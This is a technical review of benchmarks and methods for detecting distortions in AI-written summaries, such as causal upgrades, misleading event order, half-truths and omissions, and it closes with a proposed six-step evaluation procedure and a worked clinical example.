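Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They gave three models 1,000 abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between clean air in a Hawaiian town and an appetite for avocado toast, and asked for a news headline for each. GPT-4o-mini wrote a causal headline for 35.4% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 17.5%. The researchers compare these rates with 22% in press releases written by people. Their count includes hedged headlines such as "It Might Be Affecting Mastercard's Stock Prices!" The comparison with people is loose, since a model might treat an absurd abstract as a joke. All three models are also now old.

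In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attach verbatim quotes to their claims. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotes fully supported each claim and, if not, what was wrong.

| Shortfall | Claims out of 7,049, all models together |
|---|---|
| Causal upgrade: the quote reports an association and the claim a cause | 12 |
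| Scope inflation | 115 |
| Strength inflation, such as "should" to "must" | 293 |

Causal strengthening was very rare here, but guidelines consist largely of recommendations, so few of the quotes would have reported a bare association that a claim could strengthen. Each faulty claim also received only one label, and most were labeled as adding a detail missing from the quote. A claim with both an added detail and causal strengthening could have been counted only in that group. The count also depends on how well the judge detects causal strengthening.

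### Detecting a stronger causal claim

No published work seems to test MiniCheck or HHEM on this distortion alone. The closest evidence comes from models trained to detect exaggeration by comparing two statements of a finding. According to the error analysis in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), exaggerations of a correlation reported in an abstract were among the easiest cases for these models. The hardest were changes between a conditional claim, such as "might reduce", and a direct one, such as "reduces". A model can therefore learn to detect when a correlation is restated as a cause, but general-purpose detectors have not had this training.

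A developer can name the error in an LLM judge's prompt. The judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) checks summaries of financial texts for ten types of error, including inventing "cause-effect links not in the source" and putting events in the wrong order or giving them the wrong dates. This is more specific than asking whether the source supports the summary, but the judge still has to decide whether presenting an association as a cause counts as inventing a link. An example in the prompt would settle that.

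### True events in a false order

When a text lists events without dates, readers usually assume they happened in that order, and often that the earlier ones led to the later ones. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark based on this assumption. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent toward Amy, and she then breaks up with him and goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so the violence looks like a reaction to it. The name comes from film montage, in which an editor rearranges real scenes to create a new meaning.

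The researchers started with human-written summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new text from the shuffled list, one event at a time, and was told that each event came next. When it received the whole list at once, it often failed to keep the shuffled order.

To control the difficulty, the researchers counted the pairs of events that appear in the wrong order and divided by the total number of pairs. For a list of *n* events:

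ShuffleD = (pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A score of 0 means the original order and 1 a complete reversal. Suppose a source reports these four events, in this order:

1. Ben fell on the stairs.
2. Ben started taking drug A.
3. Ben moved in with his daughter.
4. Ben sold his house.

Four events make six pairs.

| Order in the summary | Pairs in the wrong order | ShuffleD | What a reader might conclude |
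|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | Ben fell before he took the drug. |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.17 | The drug may have caused the fall. |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 0.17 | Ben sold his house before he moved. |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2 | 0.33 | The drug or the move may have caused the fall. |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 0.83 | The drug had nothing to do with the fall. |

ShuffleD measures how much the order has changed, not how much harm the change does. The second and third rows have the same score, but only the second suggests that the drug caused the fall. The last row has the highest score but still keeps the fall and the drug in the correct order.

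MontageLie groups its lies into four levels of difficulty by ShuffleD: "easy" (0.80 to 0.90), "medium" (0.55 to 0.65), "hard" (0.30 to 0.40) and "extreme" (0.05 to 0.15). A lower ShuffleD means the lie is closer to the original order, which makes it harder to tell from the original. Each of the 1,303 instances contains a source, a correct summary, one lie at each level, and paraphrases of the summary and the four lies. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

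Two people checked 200 of the lies. At every level, they judged that at least 98% kept the original events intact and at least 96% changed the meaning.

### How the detectors did

The table gives each evaluator's AUROC for telling correct summaries from lies, in percent, so 50 is guessing.

| Evaluator | What it scores | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic claims | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
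| SummaC, basic version | Sentences | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| SummaC, trained version | Sentences | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 32B as a judge | Whole summary | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | Whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| ROUGE-1 | Words shared with the source | 53.9 | 54.1 | 54.0 |

FActScore performed at chance because its score is the share of claims that pass, which doesn't depend on their order. The mean and the minimum don't depend on order either, so any detector that combines separate scores in one of these ways must give the same result to a correct summary and a misleading one if both contain the same claims.

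AlignScore's 56.6% is slightly better than guessing, but that margin may have little to do with order. An evaluator that responds to order should do better on heavily shuffled texts, as the two judges did, but AlignScore did equally well at every level of shuffling. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words and ignores their order, scored 54%. People wrote the correct summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading ones, so differences in wording probably explain ROUGE-1's margin over guessing and could explain most of AlignScore's.

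Detectors that split summaries more finely did worse. FActScore, which checks atomic claims, scored nearly 14 points lower than the GPT-4o-mini judge, which reads the whole summary. This is the cleanest comparison because both used the same model. Splitting "After he fell, Ben started taking drug A" into "Ben fell" and "Ben started taking drug A" loses the order of the two events. Zheng and colleagues also credit sentence splitting for the lead that SummaC and AlignScore have over FActScore. This is less convincing, because the basic version of SummaC splits by sentence too and was barely better than guessing.

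The researchers also report that evaluators gave similar scores to the original texts and their paraphrases, some of which used flashbacks. They consider this a strength, because a summary may fairly tell events out of order if it makes the true sequence clear. But it is a strength only if the evaluator can detect a false order, since an evaluator that ignores order would also give similar scores.

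### Checking the order with DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues also built a detector, DoveScore, that checks the sequence as well as the facts. It works in three steps, all of which use GPT-4o-mini in their tests:

1. A decomposer splits the summary into events, such as "Ben fell", and descriptive facts that have no place in a sequence, such as "Ben is 71".
2. A fact checker tests each one against the source. S_E is the share of events that pass and S_D the share of descriptive facts.
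3. A sorter puts the events that passed in order twice, once following the source and once following the summary. The order score, S_EO, is 1 minus the ShuffleD between the two lists.

If α is the share of all the facts that are events, then:

DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

Suppose a summary says that Ben is 71 and gives the four events in the order 2, 1, 3, 4. All five facts pass, so FActScore would give it 1. α is 4/5 and S_EO is 5/6, so DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.87.

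DoveScore averaged 65.3% on MontageLie, almost 15 points above FActScore and more than 8 above the best other detector that splits the summary. But it was only 1 point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary with a single prompt. On the extreme level it scored 57.9%, below Qwen3 32B's 59.2%. Its main advantage over a single-prompt judge is that it can show which events are out of order.

S_EO treats every pair of events alike, so the harmless order 1, 2, 4, 3 also scores 0.87. In a summary with ten events, swapping two neighbors affects only one of 45 pairs and lowers S_EO to just 0.98, even if the swap makes a drug seem to have caused a fall that happened before it was taken.

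A sorter can easily make mistakes that large. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) reports that models reliably ordered two historical events, ordered five correctly only about half the time, and almost never got a longer list entirely right. GPT-4.1's lists were roughly in order overall, with local errors. A sorter that misplaces one pair makes a faithful summary look like an extreme-level lie. Reading the order of events from a source is a different task from recalling history, but it is also hard. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6-Luna correctly identified the relation between two events in 43.6% of before-and-after pairs narrated in chronological order and 28.2% of those narrated in reverse. The paper's statistical model could not separate the effect of the reversal from other possible causes of the drop.

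### Newer judges and naturally occurring errors

The judges in the MontageLie tests were small or are now old, and no results for today's strongest models seem to be available. The best later evidence comes from *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), which studied 192 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and annotators marked the errors, none of which had been planted.

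In one example, a person asks for fun shows, the assistant suggests one on Netflix, and the person then says they only have Peacock, another streaming service. According to the summary, the person asked for shows on Peacock and the assistant suggested Netflix. Both facts come from the conversation, but the new order makes the assistant seem to have ignored the request.

The researchers gave four judges a definition and examples of one error at a time. On summaries with turns in the wrong order, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 78.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73.4%, Llama 3.1 70B 72.7% and Qwen2.5 32B 54.4%. These results look much better than those on MontageLie, but the conversations had at most 20 turns and the prompt described the error to look for. The judges were worse at finding the sentences responsible, and GPT-5 scored 64.9% on that task. On "changed meaning", a category that includes exaggeration,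 no judge exceeded 55.1% for whole summaries, so naming an error in the prompt does not always help.

A general faithfulness check can miss timing errors that a dedicated check finds. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that turns psychiatric records into a history of each patient. Across 52 of its summaries, a faithfulness judge found 5 distorted claims and gave every summary its top rating. A separate timing check found 257 misplaced events, about 4% of the total. The two checks had different instructions, so the judge didn't necessarily fail at its own task, but a developer who ran only that judge would have concluded that the summaries were almost perfect.

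### Half-truths

A half-truth uses true statements to support a false conclusion, and it can do this even when the events are in the correct order. Suppose Ben started taking drug A, then tripped over a loose carpet and fell. The summary "Ben started taking drug A and later fell" has the right events in the right order, so DoveScore would give it a perfect score. But it leaves out the carpet, so a reader may conclude that the drug caused the fall.

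A claim can follow from the evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of those methods. It adds that splitting a text into claims may preserve its truth but not what it implies.

Some detectors, such as the one for political claims in *Beware of deception* (2023), have a separate category for half-truths. In one of the paper's examples, an advertisement says that Florida's governor, Rick Scott, cut education "to pay for" corporate tax breaks. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated this half-true, partly because the causal link between the two was unclear. But the paper's dataset takes its evidence from PolitiFact's justifications, which explain what is misleading about each claim. Someone checking a summary has only the source and has to work out what is misleading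 without that explanation.

Other systems look for the missing fact. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news item with other coverage and has a language model infer what the item left out and why. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) goes further and writes out the missing fact. Both aim to detect misinformation in news, where the missing fact could be anywhere. A fact missing from a summary must be in the source, so it should be easier to find.

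Models recognize a misleading message more easily than they explain why it misleads. In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw only a claim and its context could often predict how readers would interpret the claim. They were much less reliable at identifying what made it misleading, particularly when the cause was missing information or a changed context.

A prompt from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) could help with this. It has a model read the source as a skeptic and list everything that weighs against a claim as worded, rating the strength of each item from 1 to 5. A direct contradiction gets 5, and a firm limit the claim omits gets 4. Given the claim "Drug A caused Ben's fall", a skeptic would list the carpet. But the summary never makes that claim, so an evaluator must first write down the conclusion a reader would draw from it.

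Models may need explicit instructions for that step. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested a simpler kind of implication. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brakes, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests something less usual, such as jumping in front of it. When asked whether sentences like these implied a normal or an unusual method, the NLI model DeBERTa answered "neither" in all 188 cases. That is defensible as strict logic, but a reader would draw the inference. Gemini Flash-Lite also answered "neither" every time when asked directly. It matched the expected inference in 21.8% of cases when told to reason first, and in all 188 when the prompt explained the rule.

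## What broad tests of hallucination detectors show

Much of the evidence so far concerns one kind of distortion at a time. Researchers have also tested detectors on many kinds of error together and published an overall score for each detector. How well that score reflects a detector's ability to catch distortions depends on which errors the test included and whether the people who labelled them counted mild distortions as errors.

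### One planted error at a time

For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to introduce one error into each news summary with the smallest possible change. This produced 889 pairs of summaries that differ only in the planted error. The team specified the type of error for 693 pairs, and the workers chose it for the other 196.

The team's classification has seven types of error. A predicate error changes what happened, an entity error changes who or what was involved, and a circumstance error changes the time, duration or place. Each can be intrinsic, using material from the article, or extrinsic, using material from elsewhere, which makes six types. The seventh is a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing.

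The researchers tested 12 automatic metrics, some designed as detectors and some as general measures of text quality. They counted how often each metric scored the flawed summary in a pair below the sound one. They also computed AUROC, which compares flawed and sound summaries across different articles. The table shows results for five of the metrics on the 693 pairs.

| Metric | How it works | Flawed twin scored lower | AUROC |
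|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Computes how probable the summary is, given the article | 91.9% | 0.601 |
| QAFactEval | Compares answers to questions about the summary | 84.0% | 0.715 |
| SummaC | Compares sentences with an NLI model | 68.4% | 0.559 |
| ROUGE-2 | Counts word pairs shared with the article | 67.2% | 0.532 |
| FactCC | Uses a trained classifier | 59.5% | 0.572 |

BARTScore nearly always fell when a summary got worse, but its scores vary so much from article to article that one score on its own is not very informative. The AUROC column therefore matters more for checking a single summary.

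Most distortions of the kind discussed here would count as intrinsic predicate errors, because they keep the people and events in the source but change what the summary says about them. The best AUROC on these errors was only 0.667, compared with 0.784 on extrinsic entity errors, such as an invented name. SummaC scored 0.534, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But predicate errors can be much cruder than dropping a "may", and the results don't separate errors of certainty, scope and cause.

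One example does involve a change of status. The reference summary said that the footballer Jordan Henderson "has signed" a new contract, and a worker changed this to "is considering signing". The score fell on only 8 of the 12 metrics, but it fell on all 12 when another worker replaced "urged" with "discouraged" elsewhere in the same summary. The Henderson edit is a single case, and it reverses the more common error of presenting a possible event as completed.

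Ma and colleagues excluded omissions by design. In a pilot of their free-choice task, some workers just removed or added phrases, so the researchers excluded those pairs and told workers to keep the amount of information about the same. Only 5 of the 196 free-choice errors later fell outside their classification. They took this as support for its completeness, although they had already ruled out the errors that would have fitted it worst.

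### Edits that should not change the score

A detector should respond to errors and ignore harmless rewording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* examines the second requirement. The researchers had GPT-4o edit human-written summaries of science fiction stories, European human rights judgments and sets of computer science papers. Four of the seven edits changed the wording by paraphrasing, simplifying sentences, substituting synonyms or using a smaller vocabulary. The other three compressed the summary, restated it with negations, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source.

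The researchers intended every edit to leave the summary as faithful as before, so they treated any change in score as a weakness. The table gives mean scores on the legal summaries for four of the edits.

| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Compressed | Source sentence added | Negations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
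| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, basic version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The paraphrases give the clearest evidence of a fault. AlignScore's mean fell from 0.52 to 0.38, although the meaning should have stayed the same. A drop of that size could turn a pass into a fail at a threshold of 0.5.

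The largest drops came from the negations and are harder to interpret. The edit was supposed to produce equivalents such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". In the paper's example, however, GPT-4o changed a statement that certain solvers learn from observations into one that they do not. An NLI model classified between 54% and 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other edit. The researchers argue that checking sentences one by one exaggerates the problem, and that the summaries may be equivalent as a whole. But if many of the statements really were reversed, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were correct, and AlignScore was wrong on the science fiction summaries, where its mean rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20.

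GPT-4o was told to compress the summaries without omitting anything, but the paper's example leaves out several details, including the foul smell that leads the hero to a hidden prison. MiniCheck's mean score on the legal summaries did not change after compression, and on the stories it fell only from 0.56 to 0.53. This is correct behavior for a check of whether the source supports the summary, because leaving out a detail does not by itself add an unsupported claim.

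Adding a sentence from the source to a summary raised most of the scores because the detectors average over sentences, and a copied sentence usually scores well. A summarizer could therefore improve its score by padding a weak summary with irrelevant quotations.

A detector's score also depends on how much source text it is given. For long documents, the researchers retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and ran the detector on those. AlignScore's mean on the original legal summaries was 0.36 with single source sentences and 0.64 when the researchers included two neighboring sentences on each side. A fixed threshold would therefore produce very different results in the two settings.

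Scores on the legal texts and stories also tended to be lower for broad statements that resembled many parts of the source. Broad statements are common in good summaries, so this could cause false alarms. It could also lead a detector to flag scope inflation for the wrong reason. The study has no human judgments of faithfulness, so it does not show which low scores were mistakes.

### When a hallucination counts as harmless

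*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on summaries that language models had written without being told to make mistakes. Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge on the same collection. The best detector in the published version, RAGAS running on GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Vectara's commercial HHEM scored 55.3%, and the three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.1% and 55.2%.

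These figures come from cases chosen to be hard, so they do not describe performance on ordinary summaries. The researchers ran five detectors over a larger collection and chose articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of ten summaries. This selection makes distortions that all five detectors miss less likely to appear in the test. If every detector accepts "raises" in place of "may raise", they don't disagree, and the summary does not count toward the seven.

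RAGAS and TruLens both split a summary into claims. TruLens scored 61.1% on whole summaries, but both tools fell to about 50% when the researchers tested whether they could identify the sentences that contained the errors. They may therefore have judged some whole summaries correctly for the wrong reason.

Annotators could mark a passage as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". The guidelines' examples of unwanted passages include changing "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat" (certainty inflation) and changing "Penguins cannot fly" to "No birds can fly" (scope inflation). Both changes also produce obviously false statements. Benign passages are true but absent from the source, so an annotator can mark a dropped hedge as benign if the stronger claim happens to be true.

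For scoring, Bao and colleagues count unwanted and questionable passages as hallucinations, and benign ones as acceptable. Their annotators often had trouble telling these categories apart. After the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.749 for unwanted against consistent summaries, but 0.582 when questionable cases formed a third group. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

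### Claims that need outside knowledge

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to make the line sharper. They reused some of the FaithBench articles, added summaries by newer models such as GPT-5, and labelled 2,044 sentences. They call a summary sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document alone does not entail it, but the document and relevant knowledge about the world together do.

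In one example, an article says the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. This follows only if the reader knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. About 8% of all sentences were Out-Dependent, and 14% were unfaithful. The unfaithful ones either contradicted the document or were "Fabricated", meaning neither the document nor outside knowledge supported them.

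The researchers also found FaithBench labels that did not follow the benchmark's own definitions. Annotators unanimously called one summary consistent even though it mentioned the "2014" Booker Prize and the article said only that it was the prize's 46th year. The sentence is Out-Dependent under the new scheme, as the year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary would be.

The main test excludes Out-Dependent sentences, ambiguous sentences, and sentences that state no facts. On the rest, DeepSeek-R1 had a balanced accuracy of 78.6% and found 64.0% of the unfaithful sentences. GPT-5 found 58.1%, and MiniCheck found 27.7%.

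The prompt for the LLM judges was unusually specific about certainty. It allowed a summary to be weaker or less certain than the document, but told the judges to consider the label "Fabricated" if any part was stronger or more certain. Ding and colleagues do not report how many sentences overstated certainty or how many of those the judges caught.

That instruction also fits poorly with the formal definitions. If the document says that drug A may raise the risk of falls and outside sources establish that it does, "Drug A raises the risk of falls" is Out-Dependent by definition, but a judge that followed the prompt would probably call it Fabricated.

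### How a labelling rule can change the ranking

The table applies each set of written definitions to a summary that changes "Drug A may raise the risk of falls" to "Drug A raises the risk of falls".

| Rule | If outside sources establish the stronger claim | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment from the source | Error | Error |
| FaithBench | Benign, so scored as acceptable | Unwanted, or questionable if annotators disagree, so scored as an error |
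| Gray Zone, main test | Out-Dependent, so left out | Fabricated, so scored as an error |

The summary distorts its source in the same way in both columns, which differ only in the state of medical knowledge. Yet under two of the three rules, the distortion counts as an error in only one column.

This choice can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose a test has 200 summaries, of which 100 are sound, 50 contain fabrications, and 50 overstate their source but happen to be true. Detector A flags only the fabrications, while Detector B also flags the overstatements.

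| Rule | Balanced accuracy of A | Balanced accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment from the source | 75% | 100% |
| FaithBench | 100% | 83% |
| Gray Zone, main test | 100% | 100% |

Under strict entailment, A misses half of the errors. Under the FaithBench rule, A is perfect and B raises 50 false alarms. The Gray Zone test does not distinguish between A and B. None of these rules is wrong in itself, because some readers welcome true additions. But a score that accepts claims that are true but stronger than the source is a poor basis for choosing a detector for anyone who wants to know what the source said, such as a lawyer summarizing testimony.

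The choice of labels may also explain part of the difference between the 62.3% reported for FaithBench and the 69% that Tamber's team reported for the best method without worked examples. Tamber's team compared only unwanted and consistent summaries, leaving out the 151 of 750 that fall in between. The teams also tested different methods, which could explain some of the difference.

### Ratings of clinical-trial summaries

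A yes-or-no label cannot record that a summary gets its numbers right but hides a side effect. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used separate ratings instead. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized the registry records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One annotator then rated 51 of the summaries from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six dimensions:

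- **Factual accuracy**: whether the numerical results are correct.
- **Outcome coverage**: whether the main outcomes are present.
- **Risk and safety**: whether the summary reports harms accurately and in proportion.
- **Statistical integrity**: whether it conveys significance and uncertainty correctly.
- **Unsupported claims**: whether it avoids going beyond the data.
- **Selective reporting**: whether it balances positive and negative findings.

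This scheme covers omission more fully than the other broad tests do. Scope inflation, certainty inflation and causal strengthening would probably all lower the rating for unsupported claims, which averaged only 1.55. Selective reporting averaged 2.71.

Williams compared the human ratings with scores from a small NLI model, which estimated how strongly the trial record entailed each sentence. The mean entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the combined ratings, the best of the three NLI measures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true correlation could be moderate or almost zero. For unsupported claims, the most common problem, the correlation was −0.058, so the score gave essentially no information about them.

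According to Williams, NLI models miss such claims because the claims are plausible and do not contradict the record. That explanation fits a test for contradiction, but a good entailment test should give a low score to any claim the record does not support, however plausible. The model's mean scores were low for all three summarizers, between 0.16 and 0.25, so it may have been poor at detecting support in these records. The annotator also gave most summaries poor ratings on this dimension, which left little variation for any score to predict.

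The strongest correlation with a single dimension was between the NLI model's contradiction score and selective reporting, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.66. Williams concludes that contradiction scores are sensitive to one-sided reporting. But a rating of 3 means balanced reporting, so a positive correlation would mean that summaries with higher contradiction scores tended to be more balanced. Unless Williams reversed the scale for this calculation, a detector that flagged high contradiction scores would tend to flag balanced summaries rather than one-sided ones.

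The entailment score's weak correlation with human ratings also limits the study's main result. Giving the summarizers related research abstracts raised the mean score by 0.0125. The increase is statistically significant across 1,800 pairs of summaries, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the models made fewer unsupported claims.

### A judge that lists dropped qualifiers

The error list closest to the distortions discussed here comes from *From Tokens to Semantics*, the September 2026 study whose judge also checks for invented causes and wrongly ordered events. Its ten categories include "Omission of Qualifiers" (dropping a hedge, rather than a fact, so that a tentative claim becomes definite) and "Over-generalisation" (broadening a narrow claim).

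The researchers had a language model write fictional financial texts that invite these errors. Texts meant to make a summarizer drop qualifiers contain at least four or five heavily hedged claims, such as that one company "may acquire" another. Texts meant to invite overgeneralization limit every claim to a region, period or group of clients. Other texts put two events side by side without linking them, so that a summarizer might infer that one caused the other.

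The published results do not show whether the judge catches these errors, because the researchers treated its verdicts as the correct answers. GPT-4.1 judged each summary twice, and the researchers counted a hallucination if either verdict reported one. If both runs missed a dropped "may", the summary would be counted as sound. The judge also received a list of the key facts in each text, but its prompt did not instruct it to check whether the summary left any out.

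The detectors under test do not look at the source at all. One type, called semantic entropy, has the model write ten summaries, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. If pₖ is the share of summaries in group *k*, the score is:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

When all ten summaries fall into one group, p₁ = 1 and H = 0, which indicates no uncertainty. This happened for 99% of the hallucinated financial summaries. A model that drops the same "may" every time would also get H = 0. Even if it dropped the word only sometimes, the summaries could still fall into one group, because the method groups them by similarity in meaning, and losing a hedge barely changes that similarity.

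A variant that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups had an AUROC of 0.722 on summaries by GPT-5.4, but 0.306 on those by Llama 3.3 70B, where it tended to rank sound summaries as more suspicious than flawed ones. The judge assigned a category to every error it found, so the researchers could have broken the results down by category, but they published only one score for all ten.

### Which combinations these studies test

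The last table covers only the six studies in this section. "Tested" means a study reports a detector's results for that kind of error separately. "Partly tested" means the study's definitions, examples or edits include that kind of error, but its results combine the error with others or cover it only incidentally. The judge in the financial study does not count as a tested detector because it supplied the labels.

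| Kind of error | NLI models | Trained support classifiers | Detectors that split claims | LLM judges | Detectors that compare repeated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Tested | Tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Omission of a whole fact | Partly tested | Partly tested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Scope inflation | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
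| Certainty inflation | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Tense shift | Partly tested | Partly tested | Untested | Untested | Partly tested |
| Causal strengthening | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly tested |
| Misleading order | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly tested |

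## Building an evaluation that covers every kind of distortion

A complete evaluation has to combine several checks because no single check finds every distortion. A support check misses omissions, a coverage check misses fabrications, and both can pass a summary that tells true events in the wrong order. A few published evaluations already combine two checks.

### Scoring completeness beside faithfulness

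An early example comes from Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*. A language model first labels each sentence of a summary with a type of error or "no error". It then takes a list of key facts from the source, ideally written by people, and finds the summary sentences that convey each one. This gives three scores:

- Faithfulness = sentences without an error / all sentences
- Completeness = key facts conveyed / all key facts
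- Conciseness = sentences that convey a key fact / all sentences

In the paper's example, the summary scores 33% for faithfulness because one of its three sentences is free of errors, 75% for completeness because it conveys three of the four key facts, and 67% for conciseness because two of its three sentences convey a key fact.

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, June 2026) applied similar scores to 28 models. Its benchmark, OmniCSEval, has 1,800 conversations, ranging from short chats to long meetings and film scripts. The table compares two of the models, both now old.

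| | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all conversations | 96.4% | 81.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, all conversations | 96.3% | 59.6% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5, meetings | 98.2% | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o, meetings | 97.6% | 36.5% | 56.0% |

A ranking by faithfulness alone would show a tie, although GPT-4o left out nearly two thirds of the key facts from meetings. The prompt set no length limit, so GPT-5 may have kept more facts partly by writing more.

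The completeness score depends heavily on which facts one model selected as important. Gemini 3 Pro generated the key facts and then reviewed its own list. People judged only the facts it rejected on review, so about 94% of the final 27,631 facts had no human check. The completeness score weights all key facts equally, and the faithfulness score gives a dropped "may" the same weight as an invented name.

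### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure is a synthesis of methods from the studies described so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole. An evaluator first decides who the summary is for, then works through six steps, most of which a language model can carry out:

1. List the facts in the source that this reader needs, without looking at the summary, and grade their importance. Limits such as "over 60" get their own entries.
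2. Look for each fact in the summary. A fact that appears in altered form counts as present, because step 4 examines the alteration.
3. Match each claim in the summary with every source passage on the same subject, including qualifications that come much later.
4. Compare each claim with its passages on scope, certainty, time and status, and cause.
5. Put the events that both texts mention in order, once following each text, and list any pairs whose order differs.
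6. Run an ordinary support check on every claim to find fabrications.

The comparisons in step 4 work best as separate questions. For certainty, the judge can compare the two texts blind and in both orders, as in Belem's study. For time and status, it can label each text on its own. Step 5 works like DoveScore but keeps the list of reversed pairs instead of a single score.

Suppose a doctor who is deciding whether to prescribe drug A reads a summary of this invented source:

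> A 12-week trial of drug A enrolled 214 adults over 60. Blood pressure fell in 58% of them. Three patients fainted, and the company then lowered the dose. Drug A may interact with warfarin, a blood thinner. The company plans to test the drug in younger adults.

The summary reads:

> In a 12-week trial of 214 adults over 60, blood pressure fell in 58% of patients on drug A. The company lowered the dose, and three patients then fainted. The company has tested the drug in younger adults.

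The table shows the output of the first four steps.

| Fact in the source (step 1) | Importance (step 1) | In the summary? (step 2) | Change in the matched claim (steps 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted 12 weeks. | Supporting | Yes | None |
| It had 214 participants. | Peripheral | Yes | None |
| The participants were over 60. | Critical | Yes | None |
| Blood pressure fell in 58%. | Critical | Yes | None |
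| Three patients fainted. | Critical | Yes | None |
| The company lowered the dose. | Supporting | Yes | None |
| The drug may interact with warfarin. | Critical | **No** | No claim to compare |
| The company plans to test the drug in younger adults. | Peripheral | Yes | **Planned became done** |

Step 5 finds one pair of events reversed. In the source, the company lowered the dose after patients fainted, presumably in response. In the summary, patients fainted even on the lower dose, which makes the drug look more dangerous.

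Step 6 flags "The company has tested the drug in younger adults" because the source reports only a plan. Step 4 already found this distortion, so the evaluator counts it once. The other six claims pass, and the summary contains no person, figure or event from outside the source. A support check on atomic claims would have found this distortion but missed the other two.

The planned test also shows why the evaluator should grade how serious an error is separately from how important the original fact was. The plan hardly matters to the doctor, but falsely reporting the test as completed might lead the doctor to prescribe the drug to a 40-year-old.

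The procedure would still miss some half-truths. If nobody lists the loose carpet that tripped a patient, no later step will look for it.

### Reporting a profile

The results fit in a short profile:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing facts | 1 of 4 critical (warfarin), 0 of 2 supporting, 0 of 2 peripheral |
| Scope, certainty and cause | No changes in 7 claims |
| Time and status | 1 of 7 claims changed (a planned test reported as done) |
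| Order | 1 reversed pair (fainting and the lower dose) |
| Fabrication | None |

Averaging such results can mislead a developer who wants to rank summarizers. Suppose one longer summary omits the warfarin warning but is otherwise perfect. Another keeps every important fact but gets three trivial details wrong, such as the name of the journal.

| | Claims supported | Important facts kept | Average |
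|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the warning | 30/30 = 100% | 19/20 = 95% | 97.5% |
| Gets three trivial details wrong | 27/30 = 90% | 20/20 = 100% | 95% |

The average ranks the more dangerous summary first.

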